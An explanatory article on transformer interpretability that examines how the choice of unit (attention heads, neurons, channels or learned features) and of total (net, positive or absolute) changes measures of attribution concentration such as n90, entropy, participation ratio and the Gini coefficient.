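# How the choice of units (attention heads, neurons, learned features or edges) changes how concentrated attribution looks in a transformer

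## The units of a transformer graph and how credit is assigned to them

A transformer language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. Attribution is the attempt to divide the credit for a prediction among the many small computations between the text and the logits, by estimating how much each one contributed. Researchers use these estimates to locate the part of a model behind a behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. They also look at how concentrated the credit is, that is, whether a few parts hold most of it or thousands share it.

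How concentrated attribution looks depends on which parts of the model an analysis counts as its units. The analysis's granularity is how finely it divides the model into these units. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, divided five models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters in two ways. Counting attention heads (which move information between tokens) and MLP blocks (which transform it in place) gave between 234 and 1,188 units per model. Counting neurons, the small parts inside the MLP blocks, gave between 229,376 and 350,208. One hundred units are therefore 8 to 43 percent of a model's heads and MLP blocks, but less than 0.05 percent of its neurons.

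### The residual stream

At each token position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (768 in the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model). This vector is the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token. The model then runs through its layers, and each layer does two things. Several attention heads, working side by side, collect information from the current and earlier positions, and each adds a vector to the stream. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward block) then computes a function of the stream at that one position and adds its own vector. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, a layer does this:

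x_mid = x + Σ head(x), summed over the layer's heads

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

No step overwrites the stream, so at any depth it equals the embedding plus everything that earlier heads and MLP blocks have added. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix, which has one direction per vocabulary token, to get the logits.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on this running sum. The usual description of attention hides part of the sum, because it stacks the results of all the heads and multiplies the stack by a single output matrix. The paper splits that matrix into one block per head and shows that the product equals the sum of the heads' separate outputs. Each head is therefore a separate unit. The model's components are its heads and whole MLP blocks. A model with the shape of the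 smallest GPT-2 has twelve heads and one MLP block in each of its twelve layers, for a total of 156 components.

The sum also makes the model a graph. A component in layer 9 receives an input in which the output of a component in layer 2 is still a separate term, so the earlier one can affect the later one directly, whatever lies between. Draw a node for every component and an arrow from each to every later one that it can feed, and the result is a directed graph without loops. It runs from the embeddings to the logits. (In the Pythia models, which turn up often in this research, the heads and the MLP block of a layer run in parallel on the same input. The sum still holds, but a head cannot feed the MLP block of its own layer.)

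Elhage and colleagues then expanded small models without MLP blocks into a sum over end-to-end paths. A one-layer model has one direct path from embedding to unembedding and one path through each head. A two-layer model with twelve heads per layer has 169 paths: the direct path, 24 through a single head, and 144 through one head in each layer.

Two nonlinear steps complicate this picture. The model rescales the stream to a standard size (normalisation) before each component takes its input, and each head uses the stream to compute how much to attend to each earlier position. Most attribution methods hold the scale and the attention weights at their values on the prompt, so that the contributions along paths between components add up.

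### Neurons inside an MLP block

An MLP block multiplies its input by a matrix to get a longer list of hidden numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each of them, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. A neuron is one hidden number, taken after the nonlinearity and before the second matrix. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, wrote the block's output as

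MLP(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) · vᵢ

Here aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i, a single number that changes with the input, and vᵢ is the neuron's output vector, a fixed part of the model's weights. The formula is exact apart from bias terms, which many models lack. Newer models use gated MLPs, in which the activation is the product of two numbers computed from the input, but the sum has the same form.

The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons per block and 36,864 in all. Geva and colleagues note that only a few of the terms have a high weight on any given token. They also found that the individual terms are easier to interpret than their sum. Graduate students looked at the vocabulary tokens that each vector in GPT-2 favoured most, and could match 36.7 percent of those tokens to a concept when the vectors belonged to single neurons. For the outputs of whole blocks, the figure was 11.8 percent, excluding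 matches to punctuation and common function words.

The word "neuron" causes some confusion because papers use it in different ways. Some also apply it to the entries of the vector that an MLP block adds to the stream, which number 768 in the small GPT-2. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any axis of a model's internal vectors, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. An entry of the block's output is better called an MLP output coordinate, because it differs from a neuron in a way that matters for counting. The nonlinearity acts on each hidden number separately, which gives the hidden axes a special status. The axes of the residual stream, which the block's output shares, have no such status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. *Language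 Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bases its argument for using neurons as units mainly on this difference.

Attention heads split in the same manner. A head in the small GPT-2 produces 64 internal numbers, or channels, before a matrix projects them into the stream, and each channel is again a number times a fixed vector. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, puts channels and neurons on one footing and writes each one's contribution to the logit of a token as

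contribution = activation × (output vector · token direction)

The token direction comes from the unembedding matrix, adjusted for the final normalisation. These contributions sum exactly to the net amount that all neurons and channels add to the logit, and the embeddings supply the rest of the logit. The formula covers only direct contributions. If a neuron in layer 2 matters because it excites a neuron in layer 9, the credit goes to the layer 9 neuron. Crediting the layer 2 neuron as well requires the graph.

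### Learned features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, which the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. If that explanation is right, neurons are the wrong units, and researchers have to learn better ones from data.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small model trained to do this. It takes an activation vector y and rebuilds it from a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active at once:

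y = Σᵢ zᵢ · dᵢ + b + ε

Each feature has a direction dᵢ and an activation zᵢ, which is zero for most features on most tokens. The term b is a constant bias, and ε is the reconstruction error. Training reduces both the size of ε and a penalty on the feature activations. Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries with 64 times as many features as the vector has dimensions, and ε still accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance.

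A transcoder has nearly the same design but a different job. Dunefsky and colleagues train it to predict what an MLP block puts out from what goes in, by minimising

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and λ sets the price of active features. Either dictionary gives the block's output in the same form:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ zᵢ · dᵢ + b + ε

The difference lies in where the zᵢ come from. An SAE trained on MLP outputs computes them from MLP(x), so the original block has to run first and the SAE describes its result. A transcoder computes them from x and can stand in for the block. That makes it easier to connect features across layers. Between two transcoder features at the same token position, the direct contribution of the earlier to the later is

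zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where eⱼ is the direction in the stream that activates the later feature. The dot product depends on weights alone, so it is the same for every prompt. An SAE feature that acts on another through an MLP block has to pass through the block's own neurons, and the strength of the connection changes with the input.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features take their input at one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. To make this replacement model match the original on a given prompt, they add the reconstruction error ε back at every layer and position. Each ε becomes an error node in the graph. It has outgoing edges because it affects later computation, but no incoming edges because the learned features do not explain where it came from. The sum over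 neurons needs no error node because it leaves no reconstruction error.

### Nodes, edges and ablation

A node in one of these graphs is usually a unit at one token position. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two positions as two nodes, so the number of possible nodes grows with prompt length. Li and Subramani instead add up a unit's scores over all positions and count it once. An edge's value measures how much one node contributes to another. Ameisen and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the source's activation by a weight that sums over every linear path from source to target, including paths through attention heads. The values of a feature's incoming edges then add up to its input before the threshold that determines whether it becomes active. A circuit is a subset of nodes and edges that researchers consider responsible for some behaviour.

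Researchers test such a claim by ablating units, which means fixing a unit's activation at a value that carries no information about the current input and letting the rest of the model recompute. Zero is the simplest choice, but Li and Subramani note that it is arbitrary, since zero is not inherently neutral for a unit, and can push the model into states that never occur in normal use. Mean ablation uses the unit's average over a set of inputs. Resample ablation uses its value on a different input, and optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions.

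The choice between zero and mean ablation made only a modest difference in Li and Subramani's experiments. They ablated circuits made of the units that ranked in the top tenth on at least half of a task's examples, and compared the drops in accuracy under each kind of ablation. The drops correlated at 0.97 for circuits of components and at 0.86 or 0.80 for circuits of neurons, depending on the attribution method, so the finer units, neurons, were somewhat more sensitive to the choice.

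### Estimating credit with gradients

The most direct way to credit a unit is activation patching. Take an original input x, a counterfactual input x′ on which the behaviour differs, and a metric m that scores the output. Run the model on x, but set the unit's activation a to the value it had on x′. The fall in m is the unit's credit:

credit = m(x) − m(x, with a set to a(x′))

(Some papers subtract in the opposite order, which flips every sign.) Measuring credit this way takes one run of the model per unit. That is manageable for a few hundred components, but it is not practical for the 350,208 neurons of Qwen3-4B, the largest model in Li and Subramani's comparison, over thousands of examples. Nearly all work on fine units therefore relies on estimates.

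Attribution patching, the cheapest estimate, multiplies the change in activation by the gradient of the metric, meaning the rate at which m changes as a changes:

credit ≈ (a(x) − a(x′)) × ∂m/∂a, with the gradient taken at x

Attribution patching uses two forward passes to get the activations and one backward pass to get the gradients for every unit. It approximates the model as linear around x, so it fails where the model is not close to linear. Suppose the metric rises one-for-one with a unit's activation a until a reaches 1, then stays flat, and a is 4 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching the unit lowers the metric by 1, but attribution patching gives it no credit because the gradient at 4 is zero.

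Integrated gradients repairs this by averaging the gradient at N points along a straight line between the two inputs:

credit ≈ (a(x) − a(x′)) × (1/N) Σₖ ∂m/∂a, with the gradient taken at step k of the line

In the toy case, the gradient is 1 over a quarter of the line and 0 over the rest, so it averages 0.25. Multiplying by the change in activation, 4, gives the correct credit of 1. Versions of the method differ in what they vary along the line. Marks and colleagues vary the unit's own activation, while Li and Subramani vary the token embeddings, which shifts the whole model together. Each step along the line adds computation; Li and Subramani use five steps, and Marks and colleagues use ten. When the line runs through the activations, units that feed one another also need separate treatment, so the computation grows with the depth of the model.

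Relevance patching, or RelP, goes back to a single backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula of attribution patching but compute the gradient in a modified way:

credit ≈ (a(x) − a(x′)) × ∂m*/∂a

Here m* is the same metric computed through a version of the model that gives identical outputs on x but treats three quantities as constants in the backward pass: the normalisation scale, the attention weights, and the ratio of each activation function's output to its input. In the toy case that ratio is 1/4 at the original input, and 4 × 1/4 again gives the right credit of 1. RelP is not always exact, however. If the counterfactual activation were 2 instead of 0, RelP would give a credit of 0.5 even though patching would leave the metric unchanged. Freezing the attention weights also means that a unit gets no credit for changing where a head attends.

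Gated MLPs need one further rule, because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. For example, at x = 1, the product of 3x and 2x is 6 but its derivative is 12, so input times gradient counts the product twice. RelP corrects this by halving the gradient at such products. Arora and colleagues prove that this half rule keeps total credit constant as it passes back through a layer, which is useful for describing a unit's credit as a share of a total.

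Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked the estimates against real activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to name the person who receives something. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the activation patching results was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's advantage over attribution patching was smaller for attention outputs.

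Two attribution methods can match well on one task and still disagree elsewhere. Li and Subramani scored the same components on the same examples with integrated gradients and with RelP, and the rank correlation averaged only 0.36. The two methods' component circuits for one task had an overlap of 0.23 (the share of units in either circuit that appear in both), while the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Any comparison between kinds of unit therefore has to use the same attribution method throughout.

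### A worked example

Subject-verb agreement is the standard test for comparing units. The original input is "The parents", which calls for "are", and the counterfactual is "The parent", which calls for "is". The metric is the logit difference:

m = logit of "are" − logit of "is"

Anything that raises both verbs' scores equally, such as a general tendency to predict a verb next, cancels out, leaving the model's handling of grammatical number.

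Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent", and the metric rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation (these figures are invented). Its credit is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron that responds to the word "The" has the same activation on both inputs at that position, so it gets zero credit however active it is. The choice of counterfactual therefore determines which part of the computation the attribution explains.

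Arora and colleagues score every node this way on 300 pairs of sentences, average the scores, and keep the k highest-scoring nodes as the circuit. They then test the circuit on 40 new pairs. Besides the simple pattern, the benchmark has sentences in which other words come between subject and verb ("The secretaries near the cars have") and sentences with relative clauses ("The athlete that the managers like does").

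Two numbers grade the circuit. Write M for the full model, C for the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, C̄ for the model with the circuit itself ablated, and ∅ for the model with every unit ablated. Then, with m averaged over the test sentences,

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

circuit completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it preserves the behaviour on its own, and a circuit completeness of 0, because the rest of the model cannot produce that behaviour. Despite the name, a low completeness score means the circuit is complete. Suppose the full model puts "are" 4.0 above "is" and the fully ablated model puts it 0.5 above. If the circuit alone gives 3.3, its faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. If the model without the circuit gives 0.85, circuit completeness is (0.85 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) =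 0.1. Faithfulness can also exceed 1, when the units left out raised "is" relative to "are".

These scores depend on details of the set-up. Marks and colleagues evaluate their circuits only from layer 2 onward, because units in the earliest layers tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences use different words. They also use log-probabilities where Arora and colleagues use logits, but this doesn't change m, because the difference between two tokens is the same on either scale.

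Once a metric, an attribution method and a form of ablation are chosen, one can score heads, neurons and features on the same sentences and count how many of each are needed to reach a given faithfulness. The result is hard to predict, because a finer division may reveal either fewer routes to the prediction or more. Suppose an MLP block holds a quarter of the credit for "are". Splitting it into 3,072 neurons might show that five of them hold nearly all of that credit, in which case treating the block as one unit made the computation look broader than it is. The split might instead show a thousand neurons with a little credit each, or large credits of opposite sign that had cancelled in the block's total.

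## How to measure concentration, and why the sign of a contribution matters

Attribution gives each unit a number, and a concentration measure summarizes these numbers in a single figure. The measures in use can give very different results for the same numbers, because they differ in how they treat the many units that contribute almost nothing and the units that contribute negatively to the prediction.

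### Five measures on one small example

Suppose four units contribute 4, 2, 1 and 1 to a logit, for a total of 8. n90 is the number of units needed to reach 90 percent of the total, counting from the largest contribution down. Here 90 percent is 7.2 and the three largest units reach only 7, so n90 is 4. Dividing n90 by N, the total number of units, gives the fraction of units needed, which here is 100 percent.

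The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary (at 85 percent the answer would be 3), and n90 takes no account of how the credit divides among the units that make the cut. Entropy uses every unit's share of the total. With pᵢ for the share of unit i,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The shares in the example are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, so their entropy is 1.75 bits. Raising 2 to the power of 1.75 gives the effective number of units, about 3.4, which is how many units with equal shares would have the same entropy.

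The participation ratio is another effective number:

PR = (Σᵢ cᵢ)² / Σᵢ cᵢ²

where cᵢ is the contribution of unit i. The example gives 64/22, or 2.9. Ecologists use the same two formulas to count the species in a community, weighted by how common each one is. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of such measures, places them in one family, the Hill numbers. The member of order 0 counts every species present, order 1 is the effective number from entropy, and order 2 has the same formula as the participation ratio. The higher the order, the less the rare species matter.

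The Gini coefficient comes from the study of inequality in wealth. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, write it as

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (c₍ₖ₎ / Σᵢ cᵢ) × (N − k + ½) / N

where c₍ₖ₎ is the k-th contribution in order from smallest to largest. It is 0 when all units contribute equally and approaches 1 when a single unit out of many holds everything, so unlike the other measures it rises with concentration. The example gives 0.31.

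In a real model most units contribute very little to any one prediction. The table shows the effect of adding 996 units to the four, first with contributions of exactly zero and then with contributions of 0.01 each.

| Measure | Four units | With 996 units at 0 | With 996 units at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n90 | 4 | 4 | 821 |
| n90 as a fraction of all units | 100% | 0.4% | 82% |
| Effective number from entropy | 3.4 | 3.4 | 157 |
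| Participation ratio | 2.9 | 2.9 | 14.6 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.31 | 0.997 | 0.44 |

Units with contributions of exactly zero don't affect n90, the effective number or the participation ratio, but they substantially change the fraction and the Gini coefficient. Units with contributions near zero affect all of these measures, because 996 contributions of 0.01 add up to more than the original total of 8. The participation ratio changes least of the three counts, since squaring makes small contributions negligible in its denominator.

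Hurley and Rickard see the Gini coefficient's response to zeros as a strength. They tested fifteen measures against six criteria, and only the Gini coefficient met all six. One criterion is that adding people with no wealth should make a population more unequal. This makes sense for wealth, but less so for a dictionary of learned features, whose size the researcher chooses. A researcher could raise the Gini coefficient just by training a wider dictionary whose extra features stay inactive on the prompt.

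Dividing entropy by its maximum, log N, does not solve this. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) uses this normalisation to make its index of distributed computation independent of the number of neurons. It works when all units share the credit equally, because the score is then 1 for any N. But adding the 996 zeros to the four-unit example would lower its normalised entropy from 0.88 to 0.18.

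Results on a real model show the same disagreement. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, scored the features of sparse autoencoders on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. They compared dictionaries of different widths, from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features. The number of features above a fixed attribution threshold rose from 328 to 1,427, while the participation ratio stayed at about 280. As a fraction of the dictionary, the features above the threshold fell from 2 percent to 0.14 percent. Depending on the measure, then, attribution in the wider dictionary was more spread out, equally concentrated or far more concentrated. (The starting figure of 328 means little by itself, because they set the threshold to admit the top 2 percent of the smallest dictionary.)

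Wider dictionaries are new sets of features, not the old ones cut into pieces; splitting existing units affects the measures in its own way.

### Ninety percent of which total

So far every contribution has been positive. In a transformer many are negative, because a neuron's output vector can point away from the predicted token's direction and lower its logit. A phrase like "90 percent of the prediction" then has at least three meanings, which Oskin sets side by side:

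- Net: rank the units from most positive to most negative, and count how many it takes to reach 90 percent of the signed sum.
- Positive part: use the same ranking, but aim for 90 percent of the sum of the positive contributions alone.
- Absolute: rank the units by size regardless of sign, and aim for 90 percent of the sum of the sizes.

Suppose a model has 82 units: one contributes +4, one +2, forty +0.5 each and forty −0.5 each. The contributions sum to 6, the positive ones alone sum to 26, and the absolute values sum to 46. The number of units needed to reach 90% of the total, counting from the largest (n90), is 2 for the net sum, 37 for the positive sum and 73 for the absolute sum.

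The other measures also need a decision about sign. Putting the signed contributions into the participation ratio gives 36/40, or 0.9, which would mean less than one unit is responsible. Using absolute values gives 53. Sarkar and Deka use absolute values, while *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* squares each contribution before computing shares. Squaring removes the signs but also gives large contributors extra weight. In the four-unit example, which has no negative contributions, squaring lowers the effective number from 3.4 to 2.3.

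Oskin measured how much the choice of total matters in a model trained with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2. The 46,080 units are the model's 36,864 neurons and 9,216 attention channels. Counting whole heads instead of channels would give fewer units. Each unit's contribution is its direct effect on the logit of the predicted token. The sample was 115 predictions in which the model gave its top token a probability of at least 0.3.

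| Total | Median n90 | Share of all units |
|---|---|---|
| Net | 53 | 0.12% |
| Positive part | 11,974 | 26% |
| Absolute sum | 23,971 | 52% |

The attributions are the same in every row. Only the total changes, and the median count rises by a factor of about 450.

Heavy cancellation explains the gap. In this model, the contributions against the predicted token add up to a median of twenty times the net contribution. The supporting contributions must then add up to about twenty-one times the net, so the 53 strongest supporting units, which together reach 90 percent of the net, account for only around 4 percent of the total support. The rest of the support roughly offsets the opposing contributions.

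This also explains why the net count hardly depends on the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 80 percent reduces the count by about a fifth, and raising it to 99 percent adds about the same. Oskin takes this as a sign of robustness, and in a sense it is, but it also shows that the 90 percent is not a share of a whole in the usual sense. Further down the ranking, the running sum passes 100 percent of the net, climbs to about 2,100 percent, and comes back down only when the negative units are added.

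The same gap appears in all twelve models from other developers that Oskin tested, which range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Six of them give the spread:

| Model | n90, net | n90, absolute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 31 | 3,291 | 106 |
| GPT-2 124M | 81 | 21,390 | 264 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 208 | 66,695 | 321 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 162 | 122,212 | 752 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 210,394 | 1,102 |
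| Mistral 7B | 330 | 194,783 | 590 |

The choice of total can reverse a comparison between models. Gemma-3 1B needs more units than Llama-3.2 3B to reach 90 percent of the net, but only about half as many to reach 90 percent of the absolute sum. OPT has the least cancellation and is the only one of the twelve models whose neurons use ReLU, an activation function that turns every negative input into zero. A ReLU model that Oskin trained had a ratio similar to OPT's, 98.

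The figure of 53 also depends on the training run. Across runs that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, the median ranged from 45 to 107. The count also falls as the model's confidence rises, so counts for predictions made with different confidence are not comparable. A small count does not indicate a good model, since n90 was 1 in the worst of Oskin's failed training runs.

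### Whether the net total hides real work

If one group of units raises the logit of "are" by 20 and another lowers it by 19, the answer depends on both groups. A count against the net leaves out the opposing group, and opposition makes the count smaller. For example, adding a unit at −3 to the 82 units above reduces the net from 6 to 3. The unit at +4 now passes 90 percent of the net alone, so n90 drops from 2 to 1 even though the supporting units haven't changed. If the net is zero or negative, the count is meaningless.

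Dividing by a signed total is riskier still when a method does it repeatedly. Oskin cites work by Chen and colleagues that passes credit back through many layers, where dividing by the signed total at every step reduced the ranking of units to chance level. Using a single sum at the output avoids compounding the problem, though positive and negative contributions cancel even more one step upstream.

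Contributions can cancel because later attention heads erase an earlier head's output. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found an example in a four-layer model, described in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. Six of the eight heads in the third layer write in the opposite direction to a first-layer head, and together they remove about 91 percent of what it wrote. When the researchers hid the first-layer head's output from those six, most of the erasure stopped, so those heads are responding to it. The first-layer head's direct contribution to the gap between the model's top two tokens correlated at −0.70 with the contribution of the erasing heads.

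Attribution can therefore credit the early head with work it does not do. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the head's direct contribution favours the right answer, "bottom", over "top". But the contribution stayed the same when the researchers fed the head unrelated text, so it did not depend on the prompt.

Erasure is a problem for every choice of total. The absolute sum counts both the writing and the erasing as large contributions, even though they nearly cancel. A net total lets them offset each other in the denominator, but a count of the top-ranked heads can still include the head that writes and leave out the heads that undo it. Janiak and colleagues recommend checking direct attribution against activation patching and across varied prompts.

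Oskin's reply to the objection likewise rests on intervention. Removing the units with the largest signed contributions, at the position where the model makes its prediction, changed nearly every prediction by the time 128 units were gone. Removing the same number of random units changed at most 5 percent. That control is easy to beat, because most units contribute almost nothing and a random draw consists mainly of those. A second test compares rankings that all pick out active or influential units. It scores each by

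specificity = fall in the predicted token's logit / average absolute change in the other logits

| Ranking | Top 4 removed | Top 16 removed | Top 64 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By signed contribution | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| By absolute contribution | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| By activation size | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The signed ranking did best each time. Ranking by absolute size includes units that strongly lower the predicted token's logit, and removing those can raise it. This is good evidence that signed contributions identify the units that support a particular token, but weaker evidence about which total to use. Specificity rewards a fall in the predicted logit, so it favors rankings that exclude units that lower that logit. The positive-part count also uses the same ranking as the net count and stops later, at 11,974 units instead of 53, so comparing rankings cannot show which count is better.

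A more direct test is to check whether the opposing units form their own circuit for ruling out a particular wrong answer. In each of six models, Oskin collected a hundred pairs of positions that share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions, so the token predicted at one position is a natural rival at the other. If the model had units for suppressing that rival, the negative contributions to the rival's logit should stand out, but their ratio to the positive contributions was within 0.02 of the ratio for another plausible candidate. Removing the eight units that most opposed the rival made it the prediction in 8 to 26 percent of pairs, and Oskin reports that the same would happen with any token. The prediction changed more often, in 30 to 72 percent of pairs, when eight of the units supporting the predicted token were removed.

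Oskin concludes that the opposing contributions are mostly general maintenance of the residual stream, unrelated to the token in question. The evidence is that a fixed linear map of the incoming stream, the same for every prompt, accounts for 74 percent of what a typical layer adds. It is therefore reasonable to leave the cancelling units out of an explanation of why the model chose this token, but they still affect the logit, which is a small difference between two large sums.

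### Credit, necessity and sufficiency

The count of 53 units comes from arithmetic on a single run of the model, with nothing removed. Oskin adds two counts from interventions on the model, and the three counts measure different things about a prediction.

The first intervention tests necessity by removing the top unit, then the top two, and so on through the units that make up the 90 percent, until the predicted token changes. Some such removal changed the token for 73 percent of predictions, and among these the median number of units removed was 13. The remaining predictions did not change under any of the removals. Removing the units together changes the prediction, but each individual unit may not be indispensable. In the twelve other models, the median ranged from 6 to 34 units.

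Contributions also overestimate how much the logit falls when units are removed. If the top 16 units contribute 10 logits in total, simple addition predicts that removing them will lower the logit by 10. In practice, the logit fell by about half the predicted amount: 42 percent for the top 4 units, 50 percent for the top 16 and 47 percent for the top 64. The remaining units receive different inputs once the others are gone, and their new outputs compensate for part of the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair.

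A layer's depth also distorts the estimate, because later layers affect the output more directly. The later half of the model gets about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. But removing the top 16 units of the later half changed 32 percent of predictions, compared with 29 percent for the earlier half.

The other intervention tests which units are enough to produce the prediction. It keeps a small set of neurons and channels at one position, sets all the others there to zero, and recomputes the activations of the units it kept. The set is sufficient if the model still predicts the same token. A search for such a set starts with the units that are necessary for the prediction, adds the units that feed into any unit that has lost its input, and then removes every unit that isn't needed to keep the prediction.

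Oskin ran the search on 150 predictions. In 12 percent of them, the token embedding alone gave the right answer, so those cases provide no evidence about any set of units. The search succeeded on 115 of the rest, where the median sufficient set had 8 units. Eight random units never reproduced the token, and the eight units with the largest contributions did so only 7 percent of the time. The largest contributors are evidently not enough without the units that feed them, which a ranking by direct contribution can miss. Across the twelve other models, the median size of a sufficient set ranged from 2 to 16 units.

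The test covers only one position, so the eight units out of 46,080 are not necessarily a complete mechanism. On a prompt of 500 tokens, the model still runs in full at the other 499, and any attention channels among the eight can draw on everything computed there. The result shows that eight units have to be active at this position when the model runs normally at all the others.

The result also depends on what replaces the missing units. Using average or resampled values instead of zeros changes the share of predictions that flip in the necessity test by at most seven percentage points, but it can change the size of a sufficient set severalfold. Zeroing nearly everything at a position takes the model far from normal use, and it removes units that favor competing tokens along with those that favor the predicted one. As a partial check, Oskin replaced the missing units with the output of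 the fixed linear map, which keeps the residual stream closer to normal. A different search then found sufficient sets with a median of 18 units, compared with 16 with zeros, so small sets can also be sufficient with at least one more natural replacement.

Finally, the search needs the answer token, because at every step it checks whether the model still predicts it. The search can therefore show that a small sufficient set exists, but it cannot identify one before the answer is known. It also does not guarantee the smallest set, and there is often more than one sufficient set. When Oskin started the search from random units instead, it succeeded almost as often and found sets of the same median size. In a fifth of the cases where both searches succeeded, the two sets had no unit in common.

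## What splitting a unit does to each measure

Splitting attention heads into their channels doesn't change the model or its prediction, but it produces more contributions to summarize. If the contributions of the new units add up exactly to those of the old ones, the split is a refinement, and part of its effect on each measure follows from arithmetic alone.

Suppose four heads contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to a prediction, and each is split into ten parts. Each head's credit could be divided equally among its parts, half could go to one part with the other nine sharing the rest equally, or one part could hold all of it.

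| Measure | Four heads | Ten equal parts each | Half in one part | All in one part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n90 | 3 | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| n90 as a fraction of all units | 75% | 75% | 68% | 7.5% |
| Effective number from entropy | 3.6 | 36 | 22 | 3.6 |
| Participation ratio | 3.3 | 33 | 12 | 3.3 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.93 |

In the fourth column, reaching 90 percent of the credit takes 27 units after the split, up from 3, so the credit is spread over more units. But those 27 are 68 percent of all the units, while the original 3 were 75 percent, and the Gini coefficient has doubled. By these two measures, the finer description is also sparser.

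### Why the counts never fall

If no contribution is negative, splitting units cannot lower n90. Any k of the new parts come from at most k of the original units, and those units contribute at least as much as the k parts because their other parts contribute zero or more. So if k parts reach 90 percent of the total, k or fewer of the original units also reach it. The same argument works for any other cut-off.

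For the participation ratio, suppose a contribution c splits into a and b. The total stays the same, and a² + b² replaces c² in the denominator. Since

c² = (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

the denominator shrinks by 2ab, or stays put if one part is zero. The ratio therefore rises or stays the same. A split into more than two parts is just a series of splits into two.

Entropy follows a chain rule:

H_new = H_old + Σᵢ pᵢ Hᵢ

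where pᵢ is unit i's share of the credit and Hᵢ is the entropy of the division inside that unit. None of the added terms can be negative. *Entropy and Diversity* applies the same rule to a community of genera, each divided into species. If every unit splits into m equal parts, each Hᵢ equals log m and the effective number grows by a factor of m. The book calls the ecological version of this the replication principle: m islands of equal size, with the same distribution of species but no species in common, have m times the diversity of one island.

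The effective number is easier to interpret here than the entropy, because percentage changes in entropy can be very misleading. In the book's example, losing one species out of four lowers entropy by a larger percentage than losing 90 percent of a million species.

By the chain rule, splitting a unit with a share p of the credit into m equal parts multiplies the effective number by m^p, so splits matter most when the unit has a large share and many parts. Splitting an MLP block with a quarter of the credit into its 3,072 neurons can multiply the effective number by up to 7.4. Splitting a head with 1 percent of the credit into its 64 channels can raise it by at most about 4 percent.

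### Why the fraction never rises

Now suppose every unit splits into m parts. If n of the original units reach 90 percent of the total, their mn parts together also reach it, so the new n90 is at most m times the old one. (The same limit applies to the effective number and the participation ratio.) Since the number of units has grown by a factor of m, n90 as a fraction of all units cannot rise. It can fall to as little as 1/m of its old value, as in the last column of the table.

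Similarly, a fixed top fraction of the parts, such as the top tenth, always holds at least as large a share of the credit as the same fraction of the original units. Studies that keep the same percentage of units at every granularity, as Li and Subramani do, may therefore capture different shares of the credit at each one.

Splitting each unit into m equal parts leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged, and splitting units unequally into m parts raises it. Both results follow from three criteria in Hurley and Rickard. The coefficient stays the same when every member of a population is copied (which they call cloning) or when every contribution is multiplied by the same factor. An equal split is equivalent to copying each unit m times and dividing every contribution by m. The coefficient falls when credit moves from a larger contribution to a smaller one (the Robin Hood criterion). Such moves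 between parts of the same unit can turn any unequal split into an equal one, so the unequal split must have the higher coefficient.

Hurley and Rickard admit that cloning is a controversial criterion, and it looks doubtful when units are split. They say elsewhere that one large component is sparser than two smaller ones. Splitting every unit in half replaces each large component with two smaller ones, but it doesn't change the Gini coefficient.

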